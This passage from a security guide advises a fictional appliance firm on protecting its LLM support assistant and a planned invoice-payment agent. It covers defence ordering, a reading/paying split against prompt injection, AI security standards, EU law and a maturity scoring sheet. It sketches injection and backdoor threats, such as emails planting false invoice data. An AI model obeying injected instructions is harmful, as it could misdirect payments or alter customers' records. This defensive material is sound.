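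The support assistant needs a mixed order, because strangers can write to it and its account can edit every ticket. On the first day, an engineer can record package hashes, set the release delay, pin the model's revision and close the gateway to the internet. These steps take little work and protect much more than the tickets.

The firm should then spend about a week giving each customer a token that covers only their own tickets, before it finishes auditing the model. A bad request made with that token can reach only that customer's tickets, whether the request comes from an injected message, a poisoned chat template or a backdoor in the weights. A model audit might find the template or the backdoor, but it can't find an injection that a customer hasn't written yet.

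After the model audit and the separate accounts, the firm can work on the assistant's replies to customers. A simple program can remove any link that doesn't lead to the firm's own website, and an engineer can test it with a few dozen examples. The injection filter comes after that. If it flags 14 harmless messages a day and each takes two minutes to review, staff spend about half an hour a day on them.

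Security work on **the agent with email and payment access** should start with prompt injection. Suppose the appliance firm wants an agent to read supplier invoices, answer questions about them and pay them. The agent would read email from anyone, see private accounts and send messages and money. It would then have all three properties in Meta's rule, so it shouldn't act without human approval. The firm has to decide how to handle this before choosing packages, because that decision determines which parts the system will have.

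One workable design separates reading from paying:

1. A model with no tools reads each email and fills in a form with the supplier, invoice number and amount.
2. Ordinary code compares the form with an open purchase order.
3. If everything matches, the code prepares a payment to the bank account already on file.
4. A person approves the payment on a screen that shows the payee and amount from the payment system, without the model's summary.
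5. If anything doesn't match, a person investigates, and confirms any new bank details by calling a number the firm already had.

An injected email can still put false information in the form, but it can't add a new bank account. Replies can use fixed templates and go only to addresses on file. If the firm receives 40 invoices a day and each takes one minute to approve, approval takes 40 minutes a day. The agent also can't follow a supplier's unusual request, even when it is honest.

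The package and credential work comes next, before anyone connects a real bank account. Malware on the payment machine could skip the form, so the payment key should belong to a separate service that the model's machine can't control. An injection detector is useful after that, mainly to reduce the number of false forms people have to investigate.

If the firm wants the agent to pay whatever an email asks for, without approval or a list of permitted accounts, no filter tested so far would make that safe. The firm could still let the agent draft payments for a person to send.

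## How to score a company's practice

A large customer or an insurer may ask the appliance firm how secure its assistant is. Several organisations publish documents that could help the firm answer, but these documents measure different things, and only some produce a score.

### What the main standards measure

OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment comes closest to measuring security maturity. OWASP based it on SAMM, an older model for ordinary software. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, it has eight domains: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each has three levels, from improvised practices to continuously improved ones. Tripwire describes its aims as security, trustworthiness and compliance, which are much broader than the subject here. Secure architecture comes under design, but packages and downloaded models have no domain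 of their own. A company with good policies on fairness and privacy could therefore score well overall even if its server loads pickle files from untrusted sources.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is closer to a list of tests. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including ones on the model supply chain, infrastructure, access control and MCP. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels, and OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most live systems. The level describes how much assurance a system needs and isn't a grade for the company. OWASP has a separate standard for web applications, so a company that uses only AISVS will probably examine its models more closely than its ordinary packages.

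Some of the AISVS requirements are easy to meet on paper. For example, assessors must verify that agents' credentials "rotate on a defined schedule", and a company that replaces its keys every five years would satisfy that wording.

NIST, the US standards agency, has two relevant documents. One is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also called SP 800-218A, which is final. It covers developing models and building them into other software, but not running the resulting software. NIST calls it a starting point and "not a checklist", and gives each task a high, medium or low priority. Verifying an acquired model's integrity and provenance is a high priority, as is a design review by someone who didn't work on the design. NIST only suggests considering safer file formats, under a low-priority task. That priority seems too low for a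 company that downloads models, because loading a pickle file can run malicious code.

The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) gives each security outcome a priority from 1 to 3, with 1 the most urgent. These priorities don't measure how well a company achieves the outcomes. For companies securing their own AI systems, seven of the ten supply chain entries include the statement that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". This is mostly true, but it gives an assessor nothing to test. The draft is more useful where it recommends a software bill of materials for AI components and monitoring of network traffic around model registries.

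The profile is still an early draft. It drew more than 1,400 comments, and NIST said in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) that it would prefer to remove the priorities. It was concerned that priorities differ between industries and go out of date quickly, and that a low one could make it harder for a security team to get money for something its company badly needs. NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November 2026, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) A supplier that claims to comply with the profile is therefore referring to a text that will probably change.

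techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that the British government's voluntary code of practice has become the basis for a European standard, EN 304 223. The standards body ETSI (2025) published the current version in December 2025, with 13 principles covering design to disposal. The standard requires companies to keep an inventory, assess outside components, limit the AI system's permissions, test their incident plan, and record why they use any poorly documented model. It recommends but does not require hiring independent security testers, and it has no provisions on pickle files or remote code.

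| Document | Status in late 2026 | Who does the scoring | Packages | Hub models | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Maturity Assessment | Published | Usually the company | Within broader domains | Within broader domains | Part of the design domain |
| AISVS | Version 1.0 | Developers, testers, auditors or buyers | Mostly left to other standards | Own chapter | Several chapters |
| SP 800-218A | Final since July 2024 | No score; buyer and supplier can agree how to show conformance | Covered, with an older NIST framework | Covered | Design only |
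| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | No score | Mostly "standard practices" | Some specific advice | Covered |
| EN 304 223 | Version 2.1.1 | An assessor, using ETSI's separate guide, TS 104 216 | General requirement | General requirement | Covered |

If the appliance firm must choose one, AISVS is probably the best for testing the assistant, and the firm can add the package checks itself. The Cloud Security Alliance offers another maturity model, with a workbook that companies use to assess their own security programme. OWASP also introduced a maturity framework for AI agents in June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). That framework may suit the planned payment agent better.

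### Do higher scores go with fewer incidents?

The NIST and ETSI documents set out good practice but contain no data comparing companies' scores with their later incidents. NIST says that following its practices "should help" reduce vulnerabilities, which is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result. IBM's figures on access controls are closer to the evidence needed, but they cover only one control and only companies that had already had a breach.

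A proper study of whether scores predict incidents would score a few hundred companies, wait a year or two, and then compare incidents among companies of similar size that use AI in similar ways. Even then, companies with good monitoring would notice more of their incidents, so high scorers could report more attacks than low scorers while suffering fewer. Until someone does such a study well, it is best to treat a score as a record of which controls exist rather than a prediction of incidents.

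### Which laws apply to the appliance firm

None of these documents is a law. The Estonian standards body's entry for EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so following the standard doesn't automatically show that a company complies with EU law. But Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, thinks regulators and plaintiffs could come to use NIST's voluntary profile to judge whether a company took enough care.

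The firm's clearest duty comes from data protection law. It holds customers' names, addresses and orders, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation or its British equivalent requires it to protect them in proportion to the risk. It normally has 72 hours after discovering a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This applies whether or not the data leaked through an LLM.

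The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, which develops it and puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. ETSI notes that a company running an AI system can be a deployer and also become a provider if it changes the system. The appliance firm built its own assistant, so it is probably both, while a shop that rents a finished chatbot is probably only a deployer.

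The Act places its heaviest duties on these companies when they use AI for high-risk purposes, such as choosing between job applicants. Companies that deploy high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep logs. An assistant that answers customers' questions about blenders normally isn't high-risk, but its provider must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the company that makes the model, so a firm doesn't take on those duties just by using one.

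**The EU's Cyber Resilience Act** mainly binds manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. The firm would become a manufacturer if it sold a connected blender under its own brand or sold its assistant to other shops as software to install, but not by running the assistant on its own website.

The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026. Most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its duties, including many of those for high-risk uses. But the EU has been revising the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package that was still awaiting approval when the Spanish supervisory agency AESIA wrote its guide to conformity assessment. Older summaries may be wrong, so a company with a high-risk system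 should take its deadlines from the current text of the Act.

### A simple scoring sheet

The sheet below is an illustration, not a published standard. It scores six areas from 0 to 3. For model loading, the scores would mean:

- **0 (absent):** nobody has decided whether the inference server may run Python files that come with a model.
- **1 (written):** a rule forbids it unless someone has reviewed the files.
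- **2 (done):** every server follows the rule.
- **3 (tested):** someone tried to load a harmless model with an unreviewed Python file, the server refused, and there is a record of the attempt.

| Area | Evidence to ask for | A test that could earn a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | The latest build's software bill of materials, the lock file and the mirror's log | A package that appeared on PyPI that morning won't install |
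| Model origin | Who confirmed the publisher and how, the full revision and the file hashes | A copy with one changed byte won't deploy |
| Model loading | The server's actual start-up command, reviews of any Python files, and the server's permissions | A harmless model with an unreviewed Python file won't load |
| Architecture | A diagram of the running system, and permissions exported from the systems that enforce them | One test customer's token can't open another's ticket |
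| Prompt injection | The actions a model can request, the code that checks them, and results of repeated attacks | Instructions planted in an old ticket can't cause a forbidden change |
| Response | The plan, the people on call and notes from the last exercise | Staff replace a key on request, and the old key stops working |

The assessor should score each area by the worst system they find. If nine servers refuse unreviewed code and one accepts it, the firm hasn't earned a 2. The person who built a control shouldn't test it. If the firm says the evidence exists but can't produce it, the assessor gives the lower score.

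Scores also go out of date. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a method for continuous assessment. A simpler option for a small firm is to lower a score of 3 to 2 whenever the tested part changes, and keep it there until someone repeats the test.

The response plan also needs to cover what the firm expects from its suppliers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification. If the firm rents a hosted model, the assessor should ask whom it would call at the provider and what the contract requires that person to do.

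### Why the average misleads

Suppose the support assistant's firm scores 3 for packages, 3 for model origin, 0 for model loading, and 2 for each of the other three areas. The average is (3 + 3 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2, from which a reader might conclude that the firm does the work and only needs to test more of it.

But any model the firm downloads can run code in production, because a developer once set `trust_remote_code=True` to get an unusual model working and nobody decided whether that was acceptable. If an attacker takes over Northlab's real account and publishes a new version of `helper-8b`, the firm may approve it, record its hashes and deploy it. The hash check passes because the malicious Python file is the same one the firm approved, and the code runs inside the inference server.

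| | Packages | Origin | Loading | Architecture | Injection | Response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm today | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| After it writes a loading rule | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.17 |
| After it enforces the rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| A competitor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

The competitor has the same average, but it does restrict what a model can run. Writing the rule raises the firm's average as much as enforcing it does, even though writing it alone doesn't make the server any less exposed. Running a response exercise would raise the average by the same amount, without any change to how the firm loads models.

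It's better to report all six scores, with the lowest at the top, because reporting only the lowest would make a firm with one 0 look the same as a firm with six 0s. Each system should also have a minimum. For the support assistant, that might be 2 in every area. The payment agent should probably have a 3 for architecture before anyone connects it to a bank account.

If a firm uses only hosted models, it has no exposure from model loading, so the assessor should mark that item "not applicable" rather than give it a 3. A 3 would credit the firm for a control it doesn't have, and would be misleading if the firm later started running its own model.

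### How scores become inflated

**Policies count as practice.** *Get your AI security readiness report*, an online questionnaire from the security company Mend.io, has 25 questions and takes five minutes, an average of 12 seconds per question. One question asks whether the company keeps an up-to-date inventory of all its AI models, agents, datasets and services, which nobody can check in that time. The questionnaire may be a good way to start a conversation, but its result shouldn't go into a contract.

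An assessor can get more reliable answers by asking to see evidence of a practice instead of asking whether the practice exists. If the question is "Do you pin your models?", an engineer can easily say yes even when that's wrong. The request "Please show me the line that loads the model on the live server" takes the engineer a couple of minutes and is much harder to answer wrongly.

A company can scan every package and model, keep all the results and still miss an attack that its scanner detected, because nobody reads the alerts. ETSI's standard requires companies to log what their systems and users do ("shall") but only recommends that they analyse the logs ("should"), so a company could meet the requirement without ever reading them.

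The assessor can pick five of last month's alerts at random and ask who looked at each one and what they decided. Five is a small sample, but it can show that many alerts go unreviewed. If staff handled 90% of alerts, the chance that they could explain no more than one of the five would be about 1 in 2,000 (0.1^5 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1^4 ≈ 0.0005). A firm that closes every alert within a minute, with no comment, is also failing to review them, though less obviously.

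**The score covers only approved systems.** Suppose the appliance firm has four models in its internal registry, has checked the hashes of all four, and reports 100% coverage. A search of laptops and test servers then finds six more models that developers downloaded themselves, so the real figure is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The mistake may be honest, because whoever calculated the figure probably started from the list of approved models.

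Megas and colleagues note that existing products increasingly gain AI features, which makes inventories harder to keep current. The assessor therefore needs a list that doesn't come from the security team, such as one built from bills and network logs during an architecture review. If that takes too long, the assessor can choose three developers at random and ask each to show which models and AI tools are on their machine.

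### A one-day test

An assessor with only one day can learn a lot by asking the company where a particular package version and a particular model file are running, and timing how long it takes to answer. The company would need to answer the same question quickly in a real compromise.

1. Before the test, and with a manager's permission, the assessor puts a copy of a harmless model on one developer's laptop. The firm's registry already contains the same model.
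2. At nine o'clock the assessor gives staff the exact version of one transitive dependency and the SHA-256 hash of the model's weights file, and asks for every machine and stored container image that has either.
3. Staff answer in writing and show the searches they ran. "We think it's only on the gateway" doesn't count as an answer.
4. The assessor checks a few of the machines on the list and several that aren't on it, including the laptop.
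5. In the afternoon, staff replace a low-risk key. The assessor then tries the old one.

A complete answer within an hour is very good for a small firm. An answer the next morning is too slow, because the attacker in October's LiteLLM attack was trying stolen credentials the same day. Completeness matters as well as speed, since a firm can reply in five minutes by searching only the machines it already knows about.

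Suppose the appliance firm finds the package on the gateway and a test server in 20 minutes, because each build has a software bill of materials. It finds the model on the inference server just as quickly but never finds the copy on the laptop. Its score of 3 for model origin was based on a deployment check that works but never runs on laptops. The assessor should lower the score and record why. The firm can then decide whether to search laptops automatically or stop them from downloading models directly.

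The test covers one package and one model, so the firm could do well by luck, or by preparing if it knew the items in advance. The assessor should choose the items on the morning of the test and include a package the developers have probably never heard of. An engineer can repeat the test every few months with different items, which should take less than a day once the searches exist.
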